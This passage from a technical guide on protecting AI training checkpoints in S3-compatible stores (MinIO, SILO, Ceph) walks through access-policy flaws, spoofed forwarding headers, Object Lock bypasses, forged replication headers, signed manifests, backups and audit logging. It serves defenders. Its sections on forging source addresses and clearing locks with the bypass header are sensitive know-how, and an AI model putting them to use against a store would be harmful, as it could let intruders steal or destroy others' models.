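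A team member could therefore have set a bucket policy that let anyone download the models. They could also have deleted the bucket or set up replication to their own server. Replication is particularly dangerous because it runs with the server's credentials and continues after the administrator revokes the team member's key.

MinIO tried to fix this fault, reported as issue 20449, by dropping the slash, but withdrew the change the same day because it broke existing policies. Eleven of MinIO's own tests used the pattern for a bucket's objects to grant permission to list the bucket. Dropping the slash would also have weakened some deny rules. For example, a rule denying `s3:*` on `checkpoints/*` would no longer have protected the bucket's settings.

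SILO made a narrower repair, SN-2026-004, in its August release. It asked which actions give something new to a person who already controls every object in the bucket, and chose twelve:

- installing or deleting a bucket policy
- deleting the bucket, with or without force
- changing versioning, Object Lock, replication or the rules that expire old objects
- setting or deleting the rules for access from other websites (CORS)
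- setting limits on the bucket's traffic, or configuring inventory reports

An Allow statement for any of these actions must now cover the bucket itself. SILO's advisory lists quota and retention settings in place of the last two, but three other SILO documents give the list above. A site that depends on quotas should test the quota action separately.

Object-only grants still cover listing, bucket creation, tags, default encryption and event notifications. This is a reasonable compromise for existing customers, but it means that a policy granting listing only on `checkpoints/*` works on MinIO and SILO and fails on Amazon.

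SILO's repair was twice thought only to remove permissions, but both times it could also grant them. In one draft, a policy for `mybucke?` gained rights over `mybucket`, because the question mark matches exactly one character and the slash had previously made the name too long to match. The final version requires the policy to match the name both with and without the slash, so it can't allow anything that the old code refused.

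To check this, SILO compared 27,000 access decisions before and after the change, covering 15 resource patterns, 3 buckets, 5 object names, 20 actions and 6 forms of statement. The new code refused 144 requests that the old code had allowed, as intended, and allowed none that the old code had refused.

The upgrade can break scripts that manage buckets. If a script legitimately needs one of the twelve actions, its policy has to name both resources:

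```json
"Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints", "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*"]
```

Setting `MINIO_API_LEGACY_BUCKET_RESOURCE_MATCH=on` restores the old behaviour for the whole server, including the excess rights, and is suitable only for a short migration. The trainer's and evaluator's policies were never affected, because they list individual actions instead of using `s3:*`. Listing actions also protects stores on open-source MinIO, which will not receive the fix.

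### Source addresses that the client supplies

A policy can use the condition `aws:SourceIp` to accept requests only from certain network addresses. Behind a reverse proxy, every connection comes from the proxy, so the server has to read the client's address from a header that the proxy adds. MinIO trusted three such headers, `X-Forwarded-For`, `X-Real-IP` and `Forwarded`, no matter who sent them, so anyone could claim an approved address.

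A proxy alone doesn't solve the problem. Many nginx setups add the client's address to the end of any `X-Forwarded-For` header already present. If a client at 203.0.113.99 sends the false address 10.0.0.5, the store receives this:

```
X-Forwarded-For: 10.0.0.5, 203.0.113.99
```

MinIO used the first address, which is the false one. In 2025 it added a switch, `_MINIO_API_XFF_HEADER=off`, but this made the server ignore only `X-Forwarded-For`. A client could still send a false address in either of the other two headers.

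SILO calls this SN-2026-018. Its August release added the setting `MINIO_API_TRUSTED_PROXIES`, which lists the addresses whose headers the server may trust. The server then reads the chain from the right and stops at the first address not on the list, here 203.0.113.99. A store without a proxy should use the value `none`.

**Upgrading alone doesn't close this gap.** SILO still trusts everyone unless someone sets the variable, because a stricter default would have broken existing sites behind proxies. In a cluster, the list must also include the storage servers, since they forward some requests to each other. It should not cover a whole internal network, because every training machine on that network could then forge its address.

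SILO's documents are inconsistent about whether this setting also governs the limit on failed LDAP logins. The compatibility audit, which checked the source code, lists a separate setting for that limit, `MINIO_IDENTITY_LDAP_STS_TRUSTED_PROXIES`. A site with LDAP logins should set both.

On open-source MinIO, the proxy has to replace all three headers. In nginx:

```
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $remote_addr;
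proxy_set_header X-Real-IP       $remote_addr;
proxy_set_header Forwarded       "";
```

This protects the store only if clients can't bypass the proxy. Enforcing the address limit with a firewall is safer, because headers can't change the source of a network connection.

### Resource names that match too much or nothing

On Ceph, a mistake in a policy's resource name could expose other people's buckets, when at worst it should make the statement useless. Red Hat's *With policy specifying invalid arn, users can list content of any bucket* (2021) reports that an invalid name could give permissions to users whom the policy didn't mention.

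In the example store, a mistyped resource in the policy for an unimportant bucket could have exposed the names of all the checkpoints. Red Hat fixed this flaw within six weeks of the report, in build `16.2.0-134.el8cp`. The repaired gateway rejects new policies with this error and correctly evaluates any already stored.

MinIO's code had a different problem with the incomplete name `arn:aws:s3:::`, which has no bucket after the final colon. It accepted the name but never matched it to anything, so a Deny for that resource protected nothing, though an Allow was harmless. With `NotResource`, which applies a statement to everything except the named resource, an Allow excluded nothing and so covered every bucket.

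SILO now rejects these policies when someone tries to save them, a change labelled SN-2026-005. According to the advisory, the fix came in the 4 August release, but SILO (2026) dates the library version with the check to 24 August, so the 3 September release is the safer minimum. Policies saved earlier still load, so that an upgrade can't stop the server from starting, and administrators have to search for them. Searching the exported policies for `:::"` finds the incomplete name.

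### Two permissions for one request

S3's GetObjectAttributes request returns information about an object without its contents. According to AWS's *GetObjectAttributes* documentation, the caller needs both `s3:GetObject` and `s3:GetObjectAttributes` permissions. If the request names a particular version, the caller needs the two corresponding permissions for versions.

Ceph accepted either permission alone, according to Red Hat's *s3:GetObjectAttributes or s3:GetObject permission alone is allowing other users to perform*. Red Hat fixed this in build `19.2.1-329.el9cp`. Red Hat adds fixes to its builds without changing the main version, so a gateway that reports only 19.2.1, without the number after the hyphen, may still have the fault.

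MinIO's code also handled this request incorrectly. SILO rates the flaw, SN-2026-024, as high severity and fixed it on 12 November 2026. The flaw lets requests bypass tag conditions and the `s3:GetObject` permission through GetObjectAttributes and through a MinIO feature that reads files inside ZIP archives.

The attributes alone don't give anyone the model, but the file size suggests the number of parameters, and a checksum can confirm whether the file is identical to a published model. The ZIP part could matter more for a store that keeps packaged models, since it involves reading files.

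### Forty-eight requests with known answers

It is better to test a policy with real requests than to rely on reading it, because the text can't show how a server will interpret it. The responses can then be compared with a list of expected ones written in advance. For the example store, testing eight actions on two prefixes for each of three callers (the trainer, the evaluator and someone without a key) makes 48 cases. Testing the root key would add little because policies don't limit it.

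| Action | Trainer, `run-a` | Trainer, `run-b` | Evaluator, `run-a` | Evaluator, `run-b` | No key, `run-a` | No key, `run-b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List names | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Download | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Upload | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Copy from here to `run-a/copies/` | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Read attributes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
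| Delete | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Change an object's ACL | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Install a bucket policy that opens this prefix | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Only eight of the 48 answers are "yes". Most teams test just those, because they are the requests that training and evaluation need.

Copying has its own row because it reads one object and writes another, and the server has to check both. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-030* (2026) describes two flaws in the S3 interface of Swift, OpenStack's storage server, that let one customer copy and read another's objects. The attacker had to know the names of the bucket and the object, which is one reason to keep listings private.

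The ACL row covers a similar problem in SeaweedFS, where a request to update one object's ACL could overwrite a different object with the first one's contents, despite limits on which objects the caller could change. Version 4.40 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-77611* (2026).

A short shell function can run each case:

```bash
check() {            # expected answer, account, then the request
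  want=$1; who=$2; shift 2
  if aws --profile "$who" --endpoint-url "$STORE" "$@" \
       >/dev/null 2>err.txt
  then got=yes
  elif grep -Eq 'AccessDenied|NotImplemented|\(403\)' err.txt
  then got=no
  else got=error
  fi
  [ "$got" = "$want" ] || echo "WRONG ($got): $who $*"
}

check yes trainer s3api list-objects-v2 --bucket checkpoints --prefix run-a/
check no  trainer s3api list-objects-v2 --bucket checkpoints --prefix run-b/
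check no  trainer s3api get-object --bucket checkpoints \
      --key run-b/test /dev/null
```

For the caller without a key, the request begins with `--no-sign-request`. The function counts timeouts and other failures as errors, because they don't show that the server refused the request. Both prefixes must contain a small test object, because a request for a missing object can return "not found", which doesn't show whether the caller had permission.

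Like the signature tests, these requests should go to a staging copy with dummy files. If the store wrongly allows any request in the last three rows, the tester has to restore the store before continuing, because a deleted test file, a changed ACL or a new public policy could change later results.

To check that the test can fail, the tester can temporarily give the trainer the evaluator's policy. The script should then report exactly four wrong answers, because the trainer can now list and download `run-b` but can no longer upload to `run-a` or copy within it.

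The 48 ordinary requests would catch Ceph's GetObjectAttributes fault, since the evaluator has only one of the two permissions. Another account with only `s3:GetObjectAttributes` would test the opposite case. The 48 requests would miss the forged conditions, because ordinary clients don't send misleading headers. The tester should therefore repeat the refused listing with a contradictory `Prefix` header. At a site that limits addresses, the tester should also send a request from a forbidden address with an approved address in each of the three forwarding headers.

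The whole set should run after every upgrade and policy change, with the old and new results side by side. If a request that used to be refused now succeeds, the change may have exposed models. A newly refused request can stop a training run at its next save, just as Ceph's signature fix made uploads fail in August for some customers of *Object Storage*, a service from the hosting company ZeroServices.

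### What Ceph's public test suite adds

The Ceph project publishes s3-tests, a suite of Python tests that compares a server's behaviour with Amazon's. It is much broader than the matrix, covering bucket policies, ACLs, public access blocks and conditions on tags, as well as uploads, versions and many error messages. Anyone choosing a server can run it on a trial installation to find unsupported features before moving their data.

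The number of failed tests is a poor measure of security. MinIO fails the ACL tests because it doesn't support ACLs, which is harmless for a store that never uses them. A single failure in a test of Deny statements could matter far more. The suite labels some tests as known to fail on Ceph or Amazon, so a tester also has to check which tests were skipped.

The suite creates its own buckets and policies, so it can't show whether the trainer can read `run-b` on a particular store. It sets up user policies through Amazon's account-management interface, while MinIO uses its own administration commands, so those tests don't work on MinIO. The suite existed long before Ceph shipped the two faults described above, and it evidently didn't prevent either. It is useful for choosing a server and comparing releases, but a site still needs its own matrix.

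### Fewer conditions and more buckets

Most of these faults affected conditions, wildcards or broad grants such as `s3:*`. A policy that allows a few named actions on one named resource gives the server less to misinterpret. In many cases, a simpler control can replace a condition:

| Condition in a policy | Simpler control |
|---|---|
| Names must begin with `run-a/` | a separate bucket for each run |
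| Requests must come from certain addresses | a firewall rule |
| The connection must use encryption | no unencrypted port |
| Access ends on a certain date | a key that expires |
| The object must have a certain tag | a separate bucket for restricted models |

With one bucket per run, the trainer's policy needs no condition. It allows the trainer to list the bucket `arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints-run-a` and to read and write the objects inside. The forged `Prefix` header would then give an intruder no extra access, because the trainer may already list the whole bucket. An accidental public policy or a deleted bucket would also affect only one run.

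Using a separate bucket for each run takes more administration. Someone has to create a bucket and a policy for every run, preferably with a script, and the training software has to accept a different bucket name each time. The evaluator needs either an up-to-date list of buckets or a wildcard such as `checkpoints-*`. A wildcard can match unintended buckets. For example, `checkpoints-run-a*` also matches `checkpoints-run-archive`.

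Separate buckets aren't a perfect boundary either. The Swift flaws exposed one customer's storage to another, and MinIO's bulk-deletion flaw worked across buckets. For a few especially valuable models, a separate cluster with its own root key is safer than any policy. For ordinary runs, separate buckets are usually worth the extra work, since a short script can create them and an auditor can read each policy in a minute.

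## Keeping checkpoints from being overwritten, deleted or made unreadable

The trainer needs permission to write under `run-a/`, so a policy can't stop someone with the trainer's key from uploading a useless file over the newest checkpoint. An administrator can still make the store keep the earlier file with two S3 features, versioning and Object Lock, but flaws in MinIO's code let people bypass both.

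### Versions and delete markers

Versioning is a bucket setting that gives each upload a version ID. If someone uploads a second file under the same name, the new file becomes the current version and the old one stays in the bucket as a non-current version.

When a delete request for a versioned bucket gives only the object's name, the store keeps the existing versions and adds an empty entry called a delete marker. The object disappears from ordinary listings and downloads until somebody removes the marker. A delete request that also gives a version ID permanently destroys that version.

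Amazon S3 requires `s3:DeleteObject` for an ordinary delete request and `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` to permanently delete a specific version. MinIO's code let accounts with only `s3:DeleteObject` do both, unless a policy explicitly denied `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`. SILO fixed this as SN-2026-010 in its release of 3 September 2026.

That upgrade can also weaken an existing policy. A policy might allow `s3:*` and deny `s3:DeleteObject` to prevent permanent deletion. The old code applied the Deny to both kinds of request, but for a permanent deletion the corrected code checks only `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which `s3:*` allows. The administrator has to deny both permissions before upgrading.

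### Governance and compliance locks

Object Lock prevents an object version from being permanently deleted before a set date. In governance mode, an account with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can shorten or remove the lock by adding a special header to its request. In compliance mode, not even root can do this. Anyone with permission to set locks can extend one in either mode. A legal hold is a separate lock that lasts until an account with the right permission removes it.

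Locked objects can still appear to be deleted. *ecs objects under object lock retention still can be deleted*, a support article for Dell's S3-compatible store, explains that a lock applies to one version of an object. A delete request that doesn't specify a version therefore still succeeds and adds a delete marker, and an upload under the same name creates a new version. The locked version remains, and an administrator can restore it.

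| Protection | Overwriting with the trainer's key | Permanent deletion by an account with that right | Deletion with the root key | An intruder on the storage servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning | old version survives | lost | lost | lost |
| Governance lock | survives | survives, unless the account may bypass locks | lost | lost |
| Compliance lock | survives | survives | survives | lost |
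| Separately run copy | survives | survives | survives | survives |

The last column matters because Object Lock is a rule in the server's software. Somebody who controls the machines can erase the drives.

MinIO (2025) added the ability to turn on Object Lock for an existing bucket to AIStor in May 2025. Files already in the bucket stay unlocked until somebody sets a lock on them. On open-source MinIO, the administrator should create the bucket with Object Lock from the start:

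```
mc mb --with-lock store/checkpoints-run-a
mc retention set --default compliance 7d store/checkpoints-run-a
```

The second command locks every new version for seven days, so the trainer needs no permission to set locks.

### The lock that either of two permissions could open

MinIO's governance mode had a serious flaw from April 2020. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-25812 Detail*, the server ignored policies that denied users the right to bypass governance locks, and deleted a locked version if the delete request included the bypass header. An account that was allowed to delete versions could therefore have destroyed locked checkpoints even if an administrator had explicitly denied it the right to bypass the locks. MinIO fixed the flaw in `RELEASE.2023-02-17T17-52-43Z`. GCVE lists no workaround, and includes CISA's assessment that a working demonstration exists and that the attack can be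 automated.

The first repair covered deletion but not changes to the lock itself, so an account could still remove a lock and then delete the version. SILO fixed this flaw, SN-2026-015, on 18 October 2026, more than three years after the first repair. SILO traces the faulty logic to code that MinIO also added in April 2020.

Weakening a governance lock should take two permissions, `s3:PutObjectRetention` to change locks at all and `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` to weaken an active one. The code joined them with "or". In simplified form:

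```
faulty rule, when the request carries the bypass header:
    allow if  may set locks  OR  may bypass governance

corrected rule:
    refuse if the account may not set locks
    refuse if the change weakens an active compliance lock
    if the change weakens an active governance lock:
        require the bypass header AND permission to bypass
    otherwise allow
```

Weakening a lock here means removing it or giving it an earlier expiry date. Suppose an archivist's account may set locks and delete versions, but may not bypass governance. The old server would refuse the archivist's request to delete a locked checkpoint. But it would accept a request to clear the lock if the archivist added the bypass header, and the archivist could then delete the checkpoint.

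The same "or" also made it possible to get around a minimum lock period. A policy can require every new lock to last at least 30 days by putting a condition on the permission to set locks. An administrator who also had the bypass permission could have cut a lock to five days, because the server did not require the permission that carried the condition.

The code also let an account with no retention permissions lock an unlocked file by adding the bypass header. SILO demonstrated this with a compliance lock lasting until 2099. In the example store, the evaluator's read-only key could have locked every unlocked checkpoint for decades. Nobody could have lifted those locks through S3, so the operator would have had to erase data directly on the drives to reclaim the space. An unrelated MinIO change in April 2025 had made this possible by removing an earlier permission check.

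SILO's developers rejected the obvious-looking fix of changing "or" to "and" because it left the fault with unlocked files in place. It would also have required the bypass permission from users who sent the header when they were only extending a lock.

SILO's documentation is inconsistent about whether turning a governance lock into a compliance lock requires the bypass permission. One table lists the permission as required, but the table of implemented decisions lists it as unnecessary if the new retention date is no earlier than the current one. It is safer to assume that anyone allowed to set locks can make them irreversible. A policy condition on `s3:object-lock-remaining-retention-days` can limit how long those locks last.

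### Writes and deletions that went around the lock

Versioning depends on every upload creating a new version. Under SN-2026-016, a client could include the ID of an existing version in an ordinary upload or copy request, and the server replaced that version's contents without checking for a lock. The reply to an upload includes the version ID, so the trainer's software already has the IDs of its own checkpoints.

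Someone with the trainer's key could therefore have replaced a locked checkpoint with a malicious one. The name and version ID would have stayed the same, so an auditor comparing version IDs would have seen no change.

SILO found the same omission in archive uploads, which could carry a version ID for each file. Two other operations could replace a locked "null version", the version a bucket holds for a file written without a version ID. One was uploading a file whose name ended in a slash, and the other was the final step of a multipart upload, which is how large checkpoints normally arrive.

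Since October, SILO has refused uploads that name an existing version in any versioned bucket, with or without Object Lock, unless they come from authorised replication. Every site that accepts writes needs the update that introduced this check.

SN-2026-020, the critical bulk-deletion flaw that SILO fixed on 12 November, affects clusters with a single pool. A pool is a group of servers and drives that an operator adds to a cluster together. A cluster normally has only one pool until an operator expands it.

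An S3 bulk-delete request carries the bucket's name in its address and a list of object names in its body. SeaweedFS's gateway checked the address for `../` sequences but not the names in the body, so a user who could write to one bucket could delete objects in another (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-58372*, 2026). SeaweedFS fixed this in version 4.34.

SILO calls its flaw a path traversal, so the cause was probably much the same. It also files the advisory under Object Lock, which suggests that locks may not have protected the other bucket's files. A similar flaw in RustFS `1.0.0-beta.4` let a user with write access to one bucket put objects into other users' buckets through an archive upload, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49991* (2026).

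An administrator can test the locks on a staging store, using short dates because a compliance lock can't be undone:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Plain delete of a locked object | success, and the old version still downloads by its ID |
| Permanent deletion of a governance-locked version, with the bypass header but without the permission | refusal |
| Clearing a governance lock, with permission to set locks but not to bypass them | refusal |
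| Locking a file with the bypass header and no retention permissions | refusal |
| Uploading to an existing version's ID | refusal, with the old contents unchanged |
| Deleting a compliance-locked version with the root key | refusal |

### Files that became permanently unreadable

An intruder can also make a checkpoint unusable without deleting it. CVE-2026-34204 came from a feature for copying encrypted files between MinIO clusters. The sending cluster puts the encryption details in special headers, and the receiving cluster saves those details with the file so that it can decrypt the file later.

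MinIO accepted those headers on ordinary uploads too. According to OSV, anyone with the `s3:PutObject` permission could upload an unencrypted file along with invented encryption details. The server then treated the file as encrypted with keys that didn't exist, and every later attempt to read it failed. MinIO introduced the flaw on 28 March 2024, when it added replication for files encrypted with customers' own keys.

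In a versioned bucket, the damaged upload becomes the current version, and the earlier version should still be readable. A training job that requests the current version gets an error, but an administrator can restore the earlier one. Without versioning, the upload replaces the good checkpoint. The uploaded bytes may still be on the drives, but S3 can't return them.

SILO's *CVE-2026-34204* describes a repair that removes these headers unless the account has permission to replicate objects. A wider audit then found the same misplaced trust in many other operations, which SILO labelled SN-2026-008. Depending on the request, a client that sent replication headers could:

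- set a false modification time or checksum
- add retention dates and legal holds
- use deletion rules meant only for replication
- stop the server from sending notifications about the change

SILO's September release treats a request as replication only after checking its signature, the exact value of a marker header, and the account's permission to replicate objects or deletions. It grants full trust only if the file is also labelled as a replica. It strips the internal headers from all other requests. Only the accounts that copy data between clusters should have `s3:ReplicateObject` and `s3:ReplicateDelete`. A policy that allows `s3:*` grants both, which is another reason to list actions individually.

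For unpatched servers, MinIO recommends that a proxy refuse the encryption headers if the marker for replication is missing. That rule is too weak, because any client can add the marker. A store that receives no replication through its proxy can refuse all such headers. nginx can't match header names by their beginning without a scripting module, but HAProxy, another widely used proxy, can:

```
http-request deny if { req.hdr_names -m sub -i x-minio-replication- x-minio-source-replication- }
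```

This is only a stopgap. The proxy can't see metadata inside an archive, and MinIO's code also read some settings from there.

### One query that could exhaust the server's memory

S3 Select lets a client search a CSV or JSON file on the server and download only the matching rows. MinIO read each row into memory until it reached a line break. If the file had none, MinIO kept reading until the server ran out of memory and crashed. A single query could cause this crash (CVE-2026-39414).

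SILO's April fix limited the size of a row but did not apply the limit to a faster JSON reader that the server uses on some processors, so JSON files could still exhaust memory on those processors. The June release, SILO (2026), enforces the limit in that reader too.

This flaw doesn't damage stored checkpoints, but a training job can't save or resume while the store is down. An attacker who repeats the query can keep servers unavailable, and the trainer's account could upload a suitable file and then query it. Until a server has the fix, a memory limit on the container protects other programs on the machine, but the store will still restart.

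### What a week of checkpoints costs

A 70-billion-parameter model's full checkpoint takes 980 GB. Suppose the trainer uploads one every three hours and the store locks each for seven days:

```
8 per day × 7 days  = 56 checkpoints
56 × 980 GB         = 54.9 TB before redundancy
with 12 data and 4 parity shards:  73 TB on the drives
with 8 data and 8 parity shards:  110 TB on the drives
```

Locking fewer checkpoints saves a lot of space:

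| What the store locks | Copies held | Before redundancy | With 12 + 4 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint for 7 days | 56 | 54.9 TB | 73.2 TB |
| Every checkpoint for 1 day, and one a day for 7 | 14 | 13.7 TB | 18.3 TB |
| One a day for 7 days | 7 | 6.9 TB | 9.1 TB |
| Only the weights of every checkpoint, for 7 days | 56 | 7.8 TB | 10.5 TB |

The weights alone aren't enough to resume a training run exactly where it stopped. Locking only one checkpoint a day leaves the newest ones unprotected, so an intruder could delete up to 21 hours of saved progress.

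The mixed plan in the second row protects the newest checkpoints from immediate deletion. The team loses progress only if it discovers the problem more than a day later. If training stops on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the one-day locks will have expired and the newest surviving checkpoint could be 21 hours older than the last one saved. The same can happen if the team learns that someone tampered with the run three days ago and needs the last clean checkpoint.

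For a large run, locking everything for a week is better. It needs 41 TB more than the mixed plan, or 55 TB of drive space with 12 + 4 shards, which fits on three 20 TB drives. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, repeating 21 hours of training on 1,000 accelerators costs $42,000. A team training on eight accelerators would lose only $336, so the mixed plan makes more sense for a run that small.

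A seven-day lock won't protect against an intruder who goes unnoticed for longer, so the team should also lock one full checkpoint a week until somebody has reviewed the finished run. For a 30-day run, four weekly checkpoints take 3.9 TB. The final weights take only 140 GB, so locking them for a year costs little.

Compliance mode suits all of these, because governance mode doesn't protect against a stolen root key. The main danger of compliance mode is a mistyped retention date, and a short default retention period limits the harm from a mistake. A team new to Object Lock could start in governance mode for a week, check that its clean-up works, and then switch to compliance mode.

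An intruder can also use locks to waste space, because every file uploaded under the trainer's key gets the default lock, even junk. At 10 gigabits a second, an intruder could upload 108 TB a day that nobody can delete for a week. A quota on the bucket protects other runs, but it also stops the trainer from writing once the bucket is full. An alarm for unusual growth should go off well before then.

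After a lock expires, the file stays in the store until lifecycle rules delete it. MinIO's *Object Locking and Immutability* explains that these rules respect locks and legal holds. A rule for current versions adds a delete marker, and a separate rule for non-current versions then removes the data once its lock has ended. If the first rule acts after seven days and the second a day later, the store holds about 64 checkpoints, or 63 TB, so capacity plans need to include the extra day.

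Automatic expiry has destroyed data it should have kept. Some stores move older versions of objects to a cheaper remote system, called a tier. In MinIO's code, an expiry rule that should only have added a delete marker could also delete the remote data behind those older versions. SILO fixed this in its release of 26 October 2026. According to the release notes, the update can't restore lost data, so a remote tier is no substitute for a separate copy.

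### Why the store's checksums accept a tampered file

MinIO and SILO use a hash function called HighwayHash to calculate a checksum for each block when they write it and again when they read it. If a failing drive has changed the data, the two checksums differ, and the server can rebuild the block from the other shards.

The server's checksums work well against damaged drives but can't detect deliberate changes. If an intruder uploads an altered checkpoint with the trainer's key, or through one of the flaws that let people write without a valid signature, the server calculates new checksums from the altered file, so they match. The same limit applies to the checksums that S3 clients can attach to an upload, and to SILO's `mcli checksum verify` command, which checks a file against a checksum kept in the same store.

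The loader needs a value that an intruder in the store can't change. Before uploading, the trainer can calculate a SHA-256 digest for each file and put the digests in a list, called a manifest. It then signs the manifest:

```
find checkpoint-40 -type f -print0 | sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > checkpoint-40.sha256
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f run-a-key -n checkpoint checkpoint-40.sha256
```

The machine that loads the checkpoint downloads it to a local disk and runs these checks there:

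```
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f allowed_signers -I run-a -n checkpoint \
    -s checkpoint-40.sha256.sig < checkpoint-40.sha256 &&
sha256sum --check --strict checkpoint-40.sha256
```

Here `allowed_signers` contains the public key and comes from a separate system, such as the team's code repository. If it came from the store, an intruder could replace it along with the checkpoint. The loader must open only files listed in the manifest, because `sha256sum` doesn't report extra ones. The loader must also finish the check before PyTorch opens any file, because a malicious pickle file runs its commands during loading.

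Hashing takes little time. One processor core that hashes 1 GB a second needs about 16 minutes for 980 GB, but 128 training processes that each hash their own part at that speed need about eight seconds.

The signing key should not be kept with the S3 key in the training job's environment, because a thief who steals one will probably get the other. A small signing service can hold the signing key instead and accept manifests from the job. It should sign only manifests for names under `run-a/`, and never sign a second manifest for the same name. Then someone who takes over the training job can't produce a valid replacement for an earlier checkpoint.

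A signature alone doesn't stop an intruder from making a job resume from an old checkpoint. They could delete the three newest checkpoints, and the job would load the fourth, whose signature is still valid. The signing service should keep a log of every manifest somewhere outside the store, and the loader should get the newest manifest from the service. If that manifest's checkpoint is missing, the job should stop and alert somebody.

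Digests can also catch accidents. SILO warns that a write can still complete after the client receives a timeout. If the trainer saves again under the same name, the older write could occasionally finish last and become the current version.

Training software that automatically resumes from the bucket, such as Red Hat's, would load the file before this check. The team has to download and verify the checkpoint in a separate step, then give the training job the local copy.

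The check also works if access control fails completely. On 24 November 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in AIStore, its storage system for AI training data (unrelated to MinIO's AIStor). Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that an attacker without an account could reach one of the system's management functions and alter data. A loader with its own trusted digests would have rejected a changed checkpoint.

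Digests can't show that a checkpoint was good when the trainer signed it. If an intruder controls the job before it saves the checkpoint, the service will sign whatever the job produces.

### A copy that the store cannot delete

Signatures let the team detect a bad checkpoint, but restoring the good one requires a second copy. That copy needs to be on a system with its own administrator, its own root key and preferably different software, so that one stolen key or one software flaw can't destroy both copies.

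The backup system should fetch checkpoints from the store. If the store sends them instead, it needs a key to the backup system, and an intruder on the store could use that key to access the backup system. The backup system's key to the store should be read-only. Like the evaluator's key, it can read every run, so it needs the same care. The copies should also be encrypted, with the decryption key kept elsewhere, because each copy is another place from which thieves could steal the model.

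Ordinary replication between clusters isn't enough to protect checkpoints. It quickly copies tampered files and may copy deletions, and if the clusters share accounts, a stolen administrator key works on all of them.

The backup system can fetch one full checkpoint a day over the network. The weekly checkpoints and the final weights should also go offline, on disconnected drives or tape, where nobody can delete them over the network, whichever keys they have. An LTO-9 tape holds 18 TB without compression, enough for 18 full checkpoints, and writing each checkpoint takes about 41 minutes at the drive's full speed of 400 MB a second.

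A backup job can report success for months while producing copies that don't load. The files may already have been damaged in the store, as in the MinIO defect that made the server accept empty shards as complete. The team should try a restore before a long run starts and then about once a month:

1. Choose a checkpoint from the offline or separate copy, without using the main store.
2. Copy it to an isolated machine or a small group of GPU machines, and record how long this takes.
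3. Decrypt it and verify the manifest's signature and every digest.
4. Load the weights and optimizer state, then train for a few steps on the same data as the original run.
5. Compare the loss, the training error, with the values the original run logged for those steps.

Small numerical differences are normal when training resumes from a restored checkpoint, especially on different hardware. A sudden jump in the loss usually means that some saved state is missing or that the data is resuming from the wrong place. The people who would handle a real recovery should run the restore test, using only the written instructions and the keys they would have if the main store were gone.

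## Looking for signs of an intrusion and recovering from one

A team will restore a clean checkpoint only if it knows something is wrong with the current one. By default, MinIO, RustFS and Ceph RGW keep no detailed record of who read or changed an object, so the administrator has to turn on logging before an intrusion.

### What each server can record

MinIO and its successors produce two logs. The server log records the program's general operation and goes to the system console, where administrators can usually read it with `journalctl`. The audit log records each operation, but the server sends it only to a receiver that the administrator has set up, according to MinIO's *Audit Logging* for AIStor and SILO's *Publish Server or Audit Logs to an External Service* for SILO. RustFS also leaves audit delivery off by default, according to its *Audit Targets*.

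| Log | Default | Includes reads | Names the account | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinIO, AIStor and SILO audit log | off | yes | yes | entries can be lost while the receiver is down |
| RustFS audit log | off | yes | yes | depends on a queue of limited size |
| Ceph operations log | off | yes | since 16.2.8 | refused requests may be missing |
| Ceph bucket log, Standard mode | off | yes | yes | can fail without any error |
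| Ceph bucket log, Journal mode | off | no | no | covers only changes |

A MinIO audit entry records the time, operation, bucket, object, result, bytes sent and received, client address, access key, query parameters and request headers. The headers in MinIO's sample entry include the client's complete signature. An entry for a presigned URL may therefore contain a link that still works, so the log receiver needs almost as much protection as the store.

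On MinIO and SILO, this command sets up a receiver, and the servers then need a restart:

```
mc admin config set store audit_webhook:archive \
   endpoint="https://logs.internal/minio" auth_token="Bearer TOKEN"
```

AIStor queues entries when it can't reach the receiver, but it can lose them permanently once the queue is full. MinIO's example sets the queue limit to 10,000. The boto3 library uploads large files in parts of 8 MiB by default, so one 980 GB checkpoint produces about 117,000 entries. If the limit counts entries, the queue would fill before the trainer had uploaded a tenth of the checkpoint.

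AIStor can also exclude chosen operations from the log. Excluding individual part uploads saves most of the space and keeps the entry for the completed upload, but the team loses any trace of forged part uploads. The log should always include reads and administration commands.

On Ceph, the operations log needs its own settings:

```
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_enable_ops_log true
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_ops_log_file_path /var/log/ceph/ops.log
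ceph config set client.rgw rgw_log_http_headers \
     http_x_forwarded_for,http_x_amz_content_sha256
```

According to Ceph, this log records each successful operation, so failed attempts may appear only in the proxy's log. Ceph's log includes only the headers that the administrator lists. Red Hat (2022) added the user's identity in build `16.2.8-53.el8cp`, so logs from older builds may not show who made a request. *RGW ops log is not logging bucket listing operations*, a 2021 Ceph bug report, says that listing one's buckets left no entry. An administrator can check this on the installed release by listing the buckets and looking for the entry.

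Ceph 20 added a separate log for each bucket. In Standard mode, the gateway writes the log entry after the operation, and the client gets no error if that write fails. According to Ceph's *Bucket Logging*, the gateway also skips logging when the log bucket reaches its quota, while the operations themselves continue. In Journal mode, the gateway writes the entry first and rejects most uploads if that fails, so a full log bucket could stop a training run from saving, though deletions still go ahead. Journal mode also leaves out reads, so it is useless for detecting theft. For a checkpoint store, Standard mode with the operations log is the better choice.

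### Why the logs must leave the storage servers

An intruder who controls a storage server can delete its local logs. In the Evil_MinIO intrusion, the attackers replaced the program that writes the log, and a replacement program can omit any entry. Log entries sent to another machine are therefore good evidence only if they arrived before the replacement.

The receiver should let the storage servers add log entries but never change or delete them. It should also raise an alarm when a server stops sending entries, because anyone with MinIO's root key can remove a receiver with the same `mc` command that created it. RustFS is safer if the administrator defines the receiver through environment variables, because neither the console nor the administration interface can then edit it.

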